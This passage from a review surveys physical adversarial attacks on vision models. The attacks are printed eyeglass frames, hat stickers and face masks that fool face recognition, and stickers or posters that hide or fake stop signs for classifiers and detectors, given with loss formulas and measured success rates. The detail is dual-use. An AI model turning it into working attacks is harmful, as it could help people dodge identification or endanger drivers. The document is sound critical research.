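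The experiment used the same three people without glasses as its baseline. The classifiers always recognised them, but this did not show how much of the dodging came from wearing any glasses at all. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues later measured this for similar classifiers in *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2019) by adding harmless frames to digital photos. The 143-person classifier misidentified 27% of the photos and the 10-person classifier 8%. The harmless frames almost never made anyone pass for a randomly chosen target. Plain glasses could therefore explain part of a high dodging rate, but not the 100% success rate in impersonating Daly and Malkovich.

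### The commercial service

Sharif and colleagues also attacked Face++, a commercial service that let customers train classifiers on photos they uploaded. They trained a classifier on the same ten people. The service returned only the three most likely names with confidence scores, so no gradient was available.

The attack used particle swarm optimisation, which started from 25 random colourings of the frames and moved them all, round by round, towards the best found so far. It minimised the target's rank times the top score, divided by the target's score. A target in third place with a score of 20, behind a leader with 60, gives 3 × 60 / 20 = 9, and a target in first place gives 1. If the target was not among the three names returned, the algorithm first aimed for someone who was and continued from there.

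The attack succeeded for all four pairs of people in each of three runs, after an average of 25 to 134 queries, so a monthly limit of 50,000 offers no protection. It was tested only on digital images, and nobody printed these frames. The pair that averaged 25 queries also seems to have been an easy case. The first round uses 25 queries, so one of the random colourings probably succeeded before any optimisation, and the target was again the first author, the one with glasses in his training photos.

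### Frames from a generator

The 2016 frames have blotchy patterns unlike those on most glasses sold. In the 2019 paper, Sharif and colleagues replaced the smoothness and printability terms with examples of real glasses. They collected pictures of frames online, transferred the textures to one fixed shape, and adjusted every colour to one the printer could produce. This gave them 16,680 examples for what they call an adversarial generative net.

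The net has three parts. A generator turns random numbers into a picture of frames. A discriminator learns to tell these pictures from the real examples. The face classifier under attack stays fixed. Each update of the generator follows the direction

d = κ · d₁ + (1 − κ) · d₂

where d₁ makes the frames look more real to the discriminator and d₂ makes the classifier err. The algorithm first scales both to the same length. With κ = 0.25, misleading the classifier counts three times as much as realism. A trained generator can produce many different frames, and the researchers printed the best of 48.

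The same three people wore the new glasses in tests against four classifiers, two built on the 2016 network and two on a smaller one called OpenFace. This time the training photos included added glasses, which lowered the rate of misidentification caused by harmless frames to between 3% and 22%. The wearers turned and nodded in front of a video camera, and the researchers classified about 75 images per attack. Averaged over the 12 combinations of wearer and classifier, dodging succeeded in 97% of the images and impersonation in 68% with the generated glasses. With the 2016 method, repeated under these conditions, dodging succeeded in 67% and impersonation in 31%.

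Nearly all of the older method's shortfall in dodging comes from one person. The first author dodged three of the four classifiers in none of the images and the fourth in 36%, whereas the other two wearers dodged every classifier in at least 82%. Without him, the average would have been 95%.

The 68% average for impersonation also needs correcting, because it leaves out abandoned targets. When an attack failed, usually because the colours were too extreme to print, the researchers drew another target, and they went through 22 targets to obtain the 12 results. Counting the ten abandoned targets as zero lowers the average to 37%. The comparison with the 2016 method may also be too favourable to the new method, since it uses the targets on which the new method had worked. Four of the 12 impersonations did not exceed the classifier's threshold in any image.

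An attacker can compensate for changes in lighting. The researchers modelled how the printed colours change with brightness, then varied a lamp from the level of a dim corridor to that of a bright shop. Dodging succeeded in 96% of the images and impersonation in 61%. For the first author, leaving out the lighting model cut the dodging success rate from 88% to 40%.

In an online study, 301 people judged whether pictures of frames showed real designs. They accepted as real 61% of the real ones, 45% of the generated ones made for physical attacks, and 34% of those made with the 2016 method. They saw only flat pictures of the frames, so the results are weak evidence of whether a guard would notice the glasses on someone's face.

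### Glasses for infrared cameras

Many access-control systems use near-infrared cameras, which work in the dark and are less sensitive to room lighting. Their images have a single grey channel, which might limit what an attacker can do. Cohen and Sharif (2023) tested this in *Accessorize in the Dark* on identification systems that compare the embedding of an infrared photo with those of ordinary photos in a gallery and report the closest match. The full gallery held 358 people from a public dataset plus the three people who wore the frames.

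For impersonation, raising the similarity to the target was not enough, because small losses in printing could let someone else in the gallery overtake. Cohen and Sharif added a penalty for every person who came too close:

L = (1/k) Σ꜀ max(0, s꜀ − sₜ + 0.2)

Here k is the number of people in the gallery, s꜀ is the similarity to person c and sₜ is the similarity to the target. If the similarity to the target is 0.5, a person with similarity 0.4 adds 0.1 to the sum and a person with similarity 0.2 adds nothing. With this penalty and another for similarity to the wearer, the impersonation success rate on digital images rose from 84% to 91%. The printability term became simpler. It penalizes each pixel by its distance outside grey levels 40 to 180, the range the printer and camera could reproduce.

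In a dark room, the three wearers tried dodging and impersonation against six models, with ten photos per attack. Dodging succeeded in 98% of the photos and impersonation in 78%. One model had been trained to resist patches, and impersonation against it succeeded in only 37% of the photos. Of the 18 impersonations, 12 worked in all ten photos and two in none.

### Fixed lists, thresholds and small samples

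In *AdvHat*, Komkov and Petiushko object that the earlier eyeglass attacks targeted older models under fixed shooting conditions. They also point out that a real system also processes people who are not enrolled, so it must apply a threshold before reporting a match. The survey of physical attacks on face recognition by Wang and colleagues makes a stronger claim, citing *AdvHat*, that the 2016 glasses were not effective against state-of-the-art models.

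A threshold makes impersonation harder but dodging easier. Tests that use a fixed list of people and no threshold may therefore understate the danger of dodging, because a dodge succeeds in them only if someone else on the list scores higher than the wearer.

In *FACESEC*, Tong, Chen and colleagues (2021) added adversarial frames to digital photos, using patterns computed on surrogate models without knowledge of the target's design or training data. Dodging succeeded in 23% of photos against a fixed-list version of the VGGFace network and in 79% against a version that compares embeddings with a threshold. For FaceNet, the rates were 13% and 54%. The two versions were tested on different photos, so the gap does not isolate the threshold's effect, but the results do not support the idea that fixed-list systems are easier to dodge.

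The objection is stronger for impersonation. *On adversarial patches* (2019) tested an eyeglass patch on the embedding model ArcFace. Similarity to the target was 0.65 on the images used to compute the patch and 0.36 on the test images. A score of 0.36 would just pass in the ArcFace installation described earlier with a threshold of 0.35, but would fall far short in the one with a threshold of 0.72. Cohen and Sharif's infrared systems had no threshold, so their 78% is the share of photos in which the target was the top match, and some of those matches might be too weak to open a door.

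The 2016 study had few wearers and only six pairs of wearer and target. That is enough to show that printed glasses can work, but too few to estimate how often they would work for a new attacker. Pairs are a better measure of the sample size than images, because 75 video images of one person in one room are not independent trials, and most of the infrared impersonations either worked in every photo or failed in nearly all of them.

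The attacker's knowledge of the model probably matters more than either of these points. When Tong and colleagues tested digital frames on the fixed-list models, dodging succeeded in 98% to 100% of photos if the attacker had full knowledge of the model, but in only 3% to 23% if the attacker had none. Printed glasses also worked less well against a different model. In the 2019 study, 20% to 52% of the images that had dodged one type of network also dodged the other. In the infrared study, impersonations transferred between related models in at most 37% of photos, and never to or from the one model with a different design.

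An attacker also has to repeat the work for each wearer and often for each target, and *Adversarial Camouflage* reports that many recent physical attacks still require this. Sharing glasses can reduce the work when wearers only want to avoid recognition, which is called dodging. In digital tests, ten pairs generated using 100 people from a 143-person list allowed more than 90% of the others to do this. The small area of the frames is harder to overcome. According to *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey of ways to hide a face from recognition, it was one reason researchers moved on to larger patches and stickers.

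## Stickers on stop signs and the dispute over whether they work

Someone wearing adversarial glasses usually stands at a fixed distance from the camera, but an attacker can't control the distance and angle to a road sign, which change as a car approaches. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov et al., 2017) reported that stickers can work despite these changes. Black and white rectangles stuck on a real stop sign caused a classifier to label it a 45 mph speed limit sign. In October 2017, another team showed that ordinary object detectors still recognised these signs, and several later attacks were designed to answer that objection.

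### How RP2 computes the stickers

The method is called Robust Physical Perturbations, or RP2. It looks for the pattern δ̂ that solves

δ̂ = arg min over δ of [ λ · ‖M · δ‖ₚ + NPS(M · δ) + E[ J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M · δ)), y*) ] ]

The first term penalises the size of the change, and the attacker can raise its weight λ to get a fainter pattern. NPS is the non-printability score introduced with the eyeglass frames. The last term is the loss J of the classifier f for the attacker's chosen class y*, averaged over many photos xᵢ of the sign. The mask M confines the pattern to chosen parts of the sign, and Tᵢ fits the pattern to each photo so that it turns and shrinks with the sign.

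Eykholt and colleagues combined real and simulated variation. They photographed signs from various distances and angles and in different light, then cropped the photos at random, changed their brightness and distorted their shape. Athalye and colleagues had simulated all of the variation in their work on expectation over transformation. Eykholt and colleagues argue that simulation alone can miss physical effects that are hard to model, but using real photos means the attacker has to work out where the pattern falls on the sign in each one. To avoid this, Eykholt and colleagues went back to simulated rotations and positions when they later attacked detectors.

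The position of the stickers also affected the results, so the researchers ran the optimisation twice. In the first pass, the mask covered the whole sign and p was 1, which makes the penalty the sum of the absolute changes and favours changing few pixels. The researchers then drew a new mask around the areas where the changes had gathered and ran a second pass with p = 2, which makes the penalty the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

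To see the difference, suppose an image has two pixels and the attack must lower the loss by 1.3. Each unit of change lowers the loss by 3 at the first pixel and by 2 at the second.

| Change at the two pixels | Effect on the loss | Penalty with p = 1 | Penalty with p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43 and 0 | −1.3 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 0.3 and 0.2 | −1.3 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

With p = 1, changing only the more effective pixel gives the lower penalty, while with p = 2, spreading the change does. On a whole sign, the p = 1 penalty therefore concentrates changes in the areas where the classifier is easiest to mislead. A person still has to interpret the result and draw the mask. The code for this step is not public, and *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024) had to rely on the positions that Eykholt and colleagues published for stop signs.

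### What the two classifiers read

Eykholt and colleagues attacked two classifiers, both of which they knew in full. LISA-CNN, a small network with three convolutional layers, distinguishes the 17 most common signs in LISA, an American dataset, and classifies 91% of its test images correctly. GTSRB-CNN was trained on the German dataset GTSRB, with American stop signs in place of the German ones, and has a test accuracy of 95.7%.

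For the stationary tests, the researchers photographed each sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away (1.5 to 12 metres) and up to 60 degrees to the side. For the drive-by tests, they filmed from a car that started about 250 feet away and drove at up to 20 mph, and classified every tenth frame. A photo or frame counted as a success only if the classifier assigned it the attacker's chosen class and classified the unaltered sign correctly under the same conditions.

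| Alteration | Classifier | Chosen class | Stationary photos | Drive-by frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering a stop sign | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 15 of 15 | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti, with the words "love" and "hate" | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 10 of 15 | Not tested |
| Black and white stickers on a stop sign | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 15 of 15 | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers on a stop sign | GTSRB-CNN | Speed limit 80 | 12 of 15 | 87.5% |
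| Poster altering the arrow of a right-turn sign | LISA-CNN | Stop | 11 of 15 | Not tested |

The graffiti stickers failed five times, all within 10 feet of the sign, so distance alone did not make them fail. Some successes were narrow. From 5 feet away and 45 degrees to the side, LISA-CNN gave the sign with black and white stickers a 37% probability of being a speed limit sign and a 31% probability of being a stop sign.

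These results depend on the researchers having cropped every image by hand, so that the sign filled the picture as it did in the photos used to compute the pattern. A car would have to do this cropping itself. When the researchers later tried random crops that contained at least most of the sign, the black and white stickers produced the chosen class at an average rate of 70% against LISA-CNN and 60% against GTSRB-CNN. They caused a wrong reading of any kind at rates of 90% and 100%. The looser crops therefore reduced the attacker's control more than the hazard, because a car that misses a stop sign is in danger whichever class the sign is mistaken for.

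### The objection from distance and angle

*NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, July 2017) had already argued that a car's movement would protect it. Because a camera has a fixed resolution, fine details that mislead the model nearby blur together further away, and a pattern's effect may also depend on the viewing angle. The car would then misread the sign during only a small part of its approach, and a running majority vote over the frames would correct the error. Lu and colleagues expected attacks to be weaker at a distance, so the vote would start with many correct frames.

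They tested this with three older methods for computing faint changes. If a method limited how much each colour value could change, they set that limit unusually high, at 51 out of 255 levels. They altered 100 cropped photos of stop signs to fool the detector YOLO, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, which correspond to a few metres for a full-size sign. From 0.5 metres, YOLO detected 65% of the unaltered prints and 29% of those altered by the most effective method. From 1.5 metres, the alteration had almost no effect, as YOLO detected 28% of the unaltered prints and 27% of the altered ones.

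Lu and colleagues also attached prints smaller than a real sign to a stop sign and drove towards it several times with a camera on the windscreen. The detector classified one altered print as a sports ball in two frames and recognised it correctly in the rest. The other altered prints gave results similar to the unaltered ones.

In the same experiment, Lu and colleagues altered another 30 photos to fool a traffic sign classifier, which produced coarser patterns, and again tested the prints with YOLO. With one method, YOLO detected 7% of the altered prints from 1.5 metres, compared with 30% of the unaltered ones. From 0.5 metres, it detected 47% and 67%. The sample is small, but it suggests that a pattern can work better from further away, so the first frames in the vote might be wrong.

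The experiment is also a weak test of what an attacker could achieve, because none of the three methods optimised the pattern for a range of distances. Lu and colleagues add that much of the optimisation in their attack on YOLO targeted parts of the output unrelated to the stop sign. Within days, OpenAI's *Robust adversarial inputs* (2017) presented images that fooled a classifier at many scales and angles, and confirmed that ordinary adversarial images fail under such changes. The demonstration countered the claim that no pattern could tolerate changes in view, but it used a classifier and did not involve road signs.

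### The objection from detectors

In October 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues tested RP2 in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* by running YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the photos and videos that Eykholt and colleagues had published. Both detectors found every altered stop sign in the photos. In the videos, they found the altered signs about as well as the real ones. The paper gives no detection rates, and Lu and colleagues considered the effect too strong to need a significance test.

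Lu and colleagues explain that cropping closely around a sign and resizing the image to 32 by 32 pixels, as RP2's classifiers require, largely removes the effects of distance and slant. A sign 40 feet away and one 5 feet away then fill the same square and differ mainly in sharpness. The claim that the stickers tolerate changes in view is therefore largely untested. They add that a classifier of closely cropped signs is useful only as part of a detector.

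Detectors also place their boxes inaccurately. A box is usually scored by dividing the area it shares with the true box by the total area the two cover, and a score of 0.5 or more commonly counts as correct. A box of the right size shifted sideways by 20% of its width scores 0.8/1.2, or 0.67, so it still counts. The stickers can therefore appear in different places within the box, and their pattern has to work in all of them. Each YOLO prediction also draws on at least 64 by 64 pixels, four times as many as RP2's classifiers receive, and can use the sign's surroundings.

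This is good evidence that the 2017 stickers would not have hidden a stop sign from a car with a standard detector. It is weaker evidence about what a new pattern could do, because Eykholt and colleagues had computed theirs on two small classifiers. The October test therefore measured whether the stickers transferred to very different models, which patches often fail to do. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical pattern that fooled a detector, not that detectors were immune. In December, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) presented physical patterns that fooled YOLO and Faster R-CNN, though they required large changes to the sign.

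### RP2 computed on a detector

The RP2 team announced its own attack on detectors in *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017) and published the method the following year. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, targeted YOLO v2, which divides the image into 19 by 19 cells and predicts five boxes in each. To hide a stop sign, an attacker has to keep its probability below the detection threshold in all 1,805 boxes. The new loss is the highest of these probabilities:

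J(x) = max over all boxes b of P(stop sign in b)

If the sign's probability in three boxes is 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, the loss is 0.8, the highest of them. The optimisation lowers that probability until it falls below 0.6, then lowers whichever is highest, and continues until the sign is not detected in any box. The researchers also moved and rotated the sign at random during the optimisation. Their first patterns had failed when the sign moved within the image, which supports what Lu and colleagues had said about position. They also replaced the earlier penalty on the size of the change with a total variation penalty, because pixelated patterns worked poorly at a distance.

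They filmed two attacks, a poster covering the whole sign and a pair of rectangular stickers, starting 30 feet (9 metres) away. The table shows the share of video frames in which the detector missed the stop sign.

| Detector | Setting | Poster | Two stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2, used to compute the patterns | Indoors | 202 of 236 (86%) | 210 of 247 (85%) |
| YOLO v2 | Outdoors | 156 of 215 (73%) | 146 of 230 (63%) |
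| Faster R-CNN, transfer | Indoors | 189 of 220 (86%) | 146 of 248 (59%) |
| Faster R-CNN, transfer | Outdoors | 84 of 209 (40%) | 47 of 249 (19%) |

The white-box results show that a detector can miss a sign with only two stickers on it. The attack transferred much less well to Faster R-CNN outdoors, where the detector still found the sign with stickers in 81% of frames, so a majority vote across frames would still have detected it. Some of the misses in the other 19% may have happened without the stickers, because this version of Faster R-CNN reports a sign only when it is at least 80% confident.

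The team also tried an appearing attack by placing several copies of a sticker on a wall and a cupboard. From within 10 feet, YOLO v2 reported nonexistent stop signs in 25% to 79% of the frames, depending on the video. Eykholt and colleagues left open whether any of these attacks would mislead a complete control system. Other researchers later tested this on production cars.

### ShapeShifter

In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) attacked Faster R-CNN directly and from much further away. This detector proposes regions that may contain objects, discards overlapping proposals, and classifies the regions that remain. A gradient cannot pass through the discarding step, so Chen and colleagues ran the proposal stage in every round, treated the surviving regions as fixed, and lowered the average classification loss across them.

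The researchers printed complete replacement signs, changing the red area but leaving the white lettering intact so that people could still read it. They designed one pattern to be classified as "person", another to be classified as "sports ball", and a third to cause any error. They put each printed sign beside a real stop sign in a parking lot and drove towards them from about 200 feet (61 metres) at 5 to 15 mph.

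| Pattern | Frames | Read as the chosen class | Nothing detected | Read as a stop sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 405 | 190 | 214 | 1 |
| Sports ball | 445 | 161 | 284 | 0 |
| Any error | 367 | No chosen class; 6 read as a bird | 361 | 0 |

The detector recognised the real sign in every frame, which rules out poor light or distance as the cause of the failures. A majority vote across frames would not have helped, since the detector read an altered sign correctly in only one of the 1,217 frames. The attack was far better at hiding the stop sign than at making the detector report a particular false object.

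The patterns again worked less well on detectors they were not designed for. Chen and colleagues ran their 15 indoor photos of each pattern through seven other detectors, for 105 tests per pattern. These detectors missed the stop sign in 45 tests of the "person" pattern, 30 of the "sports ball" pattern and 3 of the pattern designed to cause an error of any kind. Chen and colleagues note that a safety-critical system would probably not use an off-the-shelf detector trained to find sports balls. The drive-by result therefore applies to an attacker who knows the car's detection model and can replace the whole face of a sign.

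### Hiding and appearing attacks on the road

*Seeing isn't Believing* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) reported tests in which stickers covering only part of the sign also worked over longer distances. Its hiding attack covered 20% to 25% of a stop sign and made two additions to the usual method. One pasted the sign into realistic road scenes during the optimisation. The other changed the detector's internal features as well as its final output, by optimising the pattern to make the altered sign's features differ from the original's.

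The realistic scenes helped more, raising the share of frames in which YOLO v3 missed the sign from 31% to 53% when the camera faced it directly from 5 to 25 metres away. Changing the internal features raised the share further, to 60%. The scenes matter because detectors use context, as Lu and colleagues had argued. In a separate outdoor test, YOLO v3 missed the altered sign in 77% of frames without its pole and in 53% with it. Attacks tested on loose signs may therefore look stronger than they would be at the roadside.

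For the appearing attack, Zhao and colleagues printed a 60 by 60 cm poster with one pattern nested inside another. YOLO v3 detects objects at three scales, and the attack needs to succeed at only one. The part that handles small objects is easiest to fool because it relies on few pixels. From far away, the whole poster looks small enough to trigger this part, while close up only its centre does. A 15 cm square at the centre, for example, looks as wide from 5 metres as the full poster does from 20. The optimisation therefore updates the whole pattern when the simulated poster is small and only the centre when it is large.

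The hiding attack worked better from farther away, succeeding in 89% of frames at 20 to 25 metres and 70% at 10 to 15 metres, though this may be partly because detectors are worse at finding small signs in general. The appearing attack worked best up close, succeeding in more than 98% of frames at 5 to 10 metres on a cloudy day. Lu and colleagues had expected a majority vote to begin with correct readings from far away, but against this hiding attack it would begin with wrong ones. Zhao and colleagues point out that a car at 60 km/h needs about 20 metres to brake, so detecting the sign at 10 metres can be too late.

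They also filmed from a moving car that started 25 metres from the sign or poster. The percentages are shares of video frames.

| Speed | Hiding, straight road | Hiding, crossroads | Appearing, straight road | Appearing, crossroads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 km/h | 75% | 64% | 63% | 81% |
| 30 km/h | 72% | 60% | 76% | 78% |

At 30 km/h a car covers 25 metres in three seconds, or about 90 frames at 30 frames a second. If the attack hides the sign in 72% of those frames, the detector still finds it in about 25. The attack would therefore work against a car that takes a majority vote across frames, but not against one that stores every sign it detects. The detector processed the recordings afterwards, so they do not show which rule a car would apply.

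Patterns computed on Faster R-CNN hid the sign from other detectors in 58% to 78% of outdoor frames, while those computed on YOLO v3 usually did so in less than 20%. The model used to compute a pattern may explain some of the disagreement between papers about how well these attacks transfer to other detectors.

Another objection is that even if the attacks work, attackers have easier options. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that an attacker could put a bag over a stop sign, knock it over or cover it with a picture of another sign, with far less effort and expertise. Self-driving cars must cope with missing signs anyway, since some blow over in the wind. Stickers could stay in place for longer, however, because human drivers still see a stop sign and may mistake the alteration for graffiti. This advantage shrinks as the patch grows, and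 it does not matter to an attacker who only wants a quick act of sabotage.

### Patches on 14,651 photographed signs

All these experiments used a few signs on a few roads. Digital tests can cover thousands of images, but many paste a flat patch onto a picture without matching the sign's angle or lighting. *REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2023) introduced a more realistic digital benchmark, with 14,651 signs in 8,433 street photos from around the world.

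Each sign comes with instructions for placing a patch on it. Software traces the sign's outline, fits a polygon or an ellipse to it, and usually finds four reference points. These determine how to tilt and stretch the patch so that it lies flat on the sign. Researchers checked every annotation by eye. A second step matches the light by changing each pixel value P of the patch to

P' = αP + β

Here β is the 20th percentile of the pixel values on the real sign, and α is the difference between the 80th and 20th percentiles. On a dim sign where these percentiles are 0.1 and 0.5, β is 0.1 and α is 0.4. Black in the patch becomes 0.1 and white becomes 0.5, so the patch keeps 40% of its contrast. To check the method, Hingun and colleagues photographed 44 pairs of real signs with and without a printed patch, and chose the geometry and lighting methods that best reproduced the real patches.

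They then compared the benchmark with a simpler simulation, which pastes a standard drawing of a sign onto a background and rotates it by up to 15 degrees. The attacker knew the detector and computed one patch for each of 11 sign shapes. The attack success rate below counts only signs that were detected without a patch, and is the share of those that the detector missed or misclassified when the patch was added.

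| Patch size | Faster R-CNN, simple / realistic | YOLOF, simple / realistic | DINO, simple / realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 inches | 73% / 39% | 89% / 39% | 57% / 28% |
| 10 × 20 inches | 88% / 56% | 91% / 53% | 73% / 38% |
| Two of 10 × 20 inches | 100% / 82% | 100% / 86% | 96% / 84% |

The simple simulation overstated every result, and no fixed correction would make it accurate. With the smallest patch, it made YOLOF look much more vulnerable than Faster R-CNN, but their realistic rates were the same. Hingun and colleagues also found no clear relationship between the simple and realistic rates across sign shapes, so a simple simulation cannot reliably show which signs are most at risk. Lighting accounted for more of the difference than geometry. Removing the lighting step raised the success rate by 23 percentage points for YOLOF and 14 for Faster R-CNN.

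Hingun and colleagues conclude that patches are less of a threat than earlier work suggested. Their evidence supports this for small patches, but the largest patches still succeeded on more than 80% of signs. They describe that size as close to what Eykholt and Zhao used, so the benchmark does not contradict the high success rates Eykholt and Zhao reported. Two patches of that size would cover about 37% of a 36-inch stop sign, which many people would notice. The benchmark may understate what an attacker could do to one particular sign, because each patch had to work on a whole class of signs.

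REAP's photos are also separate still images. *AdvScene* (2026) points out that such a benchmark cannot follow one patch as the view of a scene changes. REAP therefore improves on earlier estimates for single frames, but it cannot show how long a sign would stay hidden from an approaching car, which is what Lu and colleagues originally asked.

Many attacks still target classifiers, which leaves that question unanswered. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), which places less conspicuous patches along the edge of a sign, varies the sign's size by only 10% either way during optimisation. That range suits images already cropped to the sign, but the sign's apparent size changes far more as a car approaches.

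### Reproducing a published attack

It is also unclear whether others can repeat these attacks from the published descriptions. Hamon and Junklewitz tried to do so at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2023). They chose *GRAPHITE* (2020), which selects sticker positions automatically, because they considered it the most advanced attack with adequate documentation and code.

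The attack was studied in its white-box version, which starts with a mask over the whole image and computes a pattern that works in at least 80% of simulated views. It then removes the areas of the mask where the gradient is small and repeats the process until the attack fails, keeping the last pattern that worked. This automates the choice of mask, which RP2 leaves to a person.

Hamon and Junklewitz wrote their own version and tested it on a GTSRB classifier with ten sign classes. The paper did not describe every setting, and they had to fix technical problems in the published code. They measured how often the classifier reported the chosen class in simulated views, averaged over pairs of original and target signs. The published figure was 77.5%, and their version reached 75.4% with the same kinds of simulated change. With a different set of changes, the rate fell to 55.0%.

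The original result was therefore largely reproducible, but it depended on testing the pattern under the conditions used to compute it. Larger changes lowered the success rate more. In another digital test, the rate fell from 70% without added changes to 23% after a strong change of perspective. Different combinations of errors in the patch's colour and placement with changes in perspective, brightness and saturation reduced it to between 7% and 18%.

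Hamon and Junklewitz printed patches on ordinary paper, attached them to a real European stop sign and photographed it in a laboratory. The attack tolerated changes in light fairly well, but small changes in the camera's angle and direction could determine whether it worked. Despite their expertise in AI and cybersecurity, they could not find a reliable way to make robust physical patches. They had limited time and tested one attack, so a determined attacker might do better. Their experience suggests that an attacker needs more than published code, and that much of the work is in printing and placing the patch.

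## Stickers, masks and screens used to avoid being recognised

In 2019 Komkov and Petiushko introduced AdvHat, a dodging attack that needs only a pattern printed on a rectangle of paper with an ordinary colour printer and stuck to the front of a hat. Later attacks put the pattern on a face mask, the forehead or a phone screen. Some researchers present such attacks as protection against surveillance.

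### A paper sticker on a hat

AdvHat targets ArcFace, which compares embeddings. There is no probability of the wearer's name to lower, so the attack lowers the similarity score directly:

L = cos(eₓ, eₐ) + λ · TV

Here eₓ is the embedding of a photo with the sticker, eₐ that of an ordinary photo of the same person, and TV is total variation, the smoothness penalty from the eyeglass attack, weighted by λ = 0.0001. The attacker needs the model and a few photos of himself. He does not need to know who else is enrolled or which threshold the operator has set, because he makes the similarity as low as he can.

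A flat sticker curves when it is stuck to a hat, so its outer parts turn away from the camera and look narrower. Komkov and Petiushko model the curve as a parabola, z = a · x², where x is the sideways distance from the sticker's centre and z is the distance backwards. Paper does not stretch, so a point 10 cm from the centre of the flat sheet stays 10 cm from it along the curve. If a is 0.05 and lengths are in centimetres, that point ends up 8.9 cm to the side and 4.0 cm back. From the front, the inner 5 cm of paper looks 4.8 cm wide and the outer 5 cm looks 4.1 cm wide.

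The algorithm also tilts the sticker to match the hat, pastes it onto a face photo of 600 by 600 pixels and shrinks the result to the 112 by 112 pixels that ArcFace receives. Pasting before shrinking blends the sticker's edges with the surrounding pixels, as happens in a real photo. The algorithm varies the curve, tilt and position slightly during optimisation because the attacker cannot measure them exactly.

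When Komkov and Petiushko let the algorithm adjust the sticker's position too, the sticker always moved down towards the eyes. The resulting patterns resembled raised eyebrows.

Komkov and Petiushko tested the attack on ten people aged 5 to 36, each with a personal sticker and a hat pulled down to the eyes. When the wearers faced the camera in even light, only one of the ten kept a similarity above 0.2 to their own record. For eight, the sticker lowered the similarity by more than 0.5 compared with the hat alone. The other two were children under ten, whose similarity was lower to begin with. Komkov and Petiushko give no success rate because it would depend on the threshold for a match, which for ArcFace ranges from 0.328 to 0.823 depending on how many false matches the operator accepts. A similarity of 0.2 is below that whole range.

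Four of the ten then reused their stickers with eight head positions and three kinds of lighting. The attack still worked, though less well. Similarity stayed below 0.2 when the head leaned forward and rose as the head tilted back, which left less of the sticker in view. The stickers also lowered similarity on other public face models, but less than on ArcFace.

*On adversarial patches*, published two months later, measures the shape of the face instead of assuming a parabola. The attacker prints a chessboard, wears it where the patch will go, takes photos from several angles and marks the corners of the squares. The algorithm then fits the adversarial pattern to each square separately, so the pattern can follow the shape of a forehead or a nose.

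Two of the paper's authors wore the resulting greyscale patches. The patches aimed at impersonation, but they also lowered the wearer's similarity to his own record, which had been 0.65 to 0.70:

| Patch | Photos used to compute it | New photos, patch added digitally | New photos, printed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Forehead | −0.05 | 0.27 | 0.32 |

Most of the loss came from moving to new photos, and printing added little to it. The forehead patch was computed from only four photos, so more photos might have helped more than a better printer. A third patch, worn on the nose, failed in physical tests even when the researchers enlarged it.

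### One mask for many wearers

An AdvHat sticker works for one person. Zolfi, Avidan and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Mask*, looked for a single pattern that anyone could wear on a fabric face mask, a common sight during the COVID-19 pandemic. They minimise

L(M) = E[ (1/n) Σⱼ (cos(fⱼ(R(M, x)), eⱼ) + 1) / 2 ] + λ · TV(M)

where M is the mask's pattern, R(M, x) is photo x with the mask added, fⱼ is one of n face models and eⱼ is that model's embedding of the person without a mask. The average E covers photos of many people and random changes to the mask. Adding 1 and halving puts the cosine on a scale from 0 to 1, the same as the smoothness term.

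To fit the mask, software estimates the three-dimensional shape of the face and flattens it into a map on which each facial feature has a fixed place. The algorithm places the mask on this map, shifts and rotates it slightly, changes its colours at random, and projects the map back onto the photo. Gradients can pass through all these steps to the mask's pixels. The researchers used 500 photos of 100 people, 50 of whom were women.

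In digital tests on other people, the mask lowered the average similarity from about 0.7 to 0.1. A mask computed for one person lowered it by only about 0.1 more, so an attacker loses little by using a shared pattern. Because the patterns looked like the lower half of a face, Zolfi and colleagues also tested masks printed with the lower face of a real man or woman, which lowered the similarity to about 0.45.

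For the physical test, 15 men and 15 women walked along a corridor towards a surveillance camera, once for each type of mask. The system used the same ArcFace model the researchers had used to compute the pattern, with a threshold of 0.38. Its records included photos with digitally added masks, which made masked people easier to recognise. The percentages are based only on frames in which the system detected a face.

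| Mask | Frames in which the system recognised the wearer |
|---|---|
| None | 74.8% |
| Standard blue mask | 53.0% |
| Random colours | 54.8% |
| Lower face of a man | 30.9% |
| Lower face of a woman | 28.4% |
| Adversarial pattern on fabric | 5.7% |
| Adversarial pattern on paper | 4.6% |

The system counted a person as identified only after recognising them in at least seven of ten consecutive frames. It identified one of the 30 people when they wore the adversarial fabric mask, and at least 25 when they wore each of the control masks.

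As with traffic signs, the rate per frame can be misleading. The system recognised people wearing the mask with a woman's face in only 28% of frames but identified at least 25 of the 30 people. If the recognised frames had been scattered at random, fewer than 1% of ten-frame windows would have contained seven of them. They were probably clustered, perhaps when the person was at the distance or angle best for recognition. A dodging attack against such a system has to prevent every such cluster, which a low average rate does not guarantee.

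The corridor test was a white-box attack, though Zolfi and colleagues report a similar effect when they ran the recorded faces through other models. When they digitally replaced the adversarial mask in the recordings with a standard blue one, the share of frames in which the wearer was recognised rose from 5.7% to 57.3%. This is good evidence that the printed pattern, and not just the covered mouth and nose, caused most of the failures.

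### Searching without gradients

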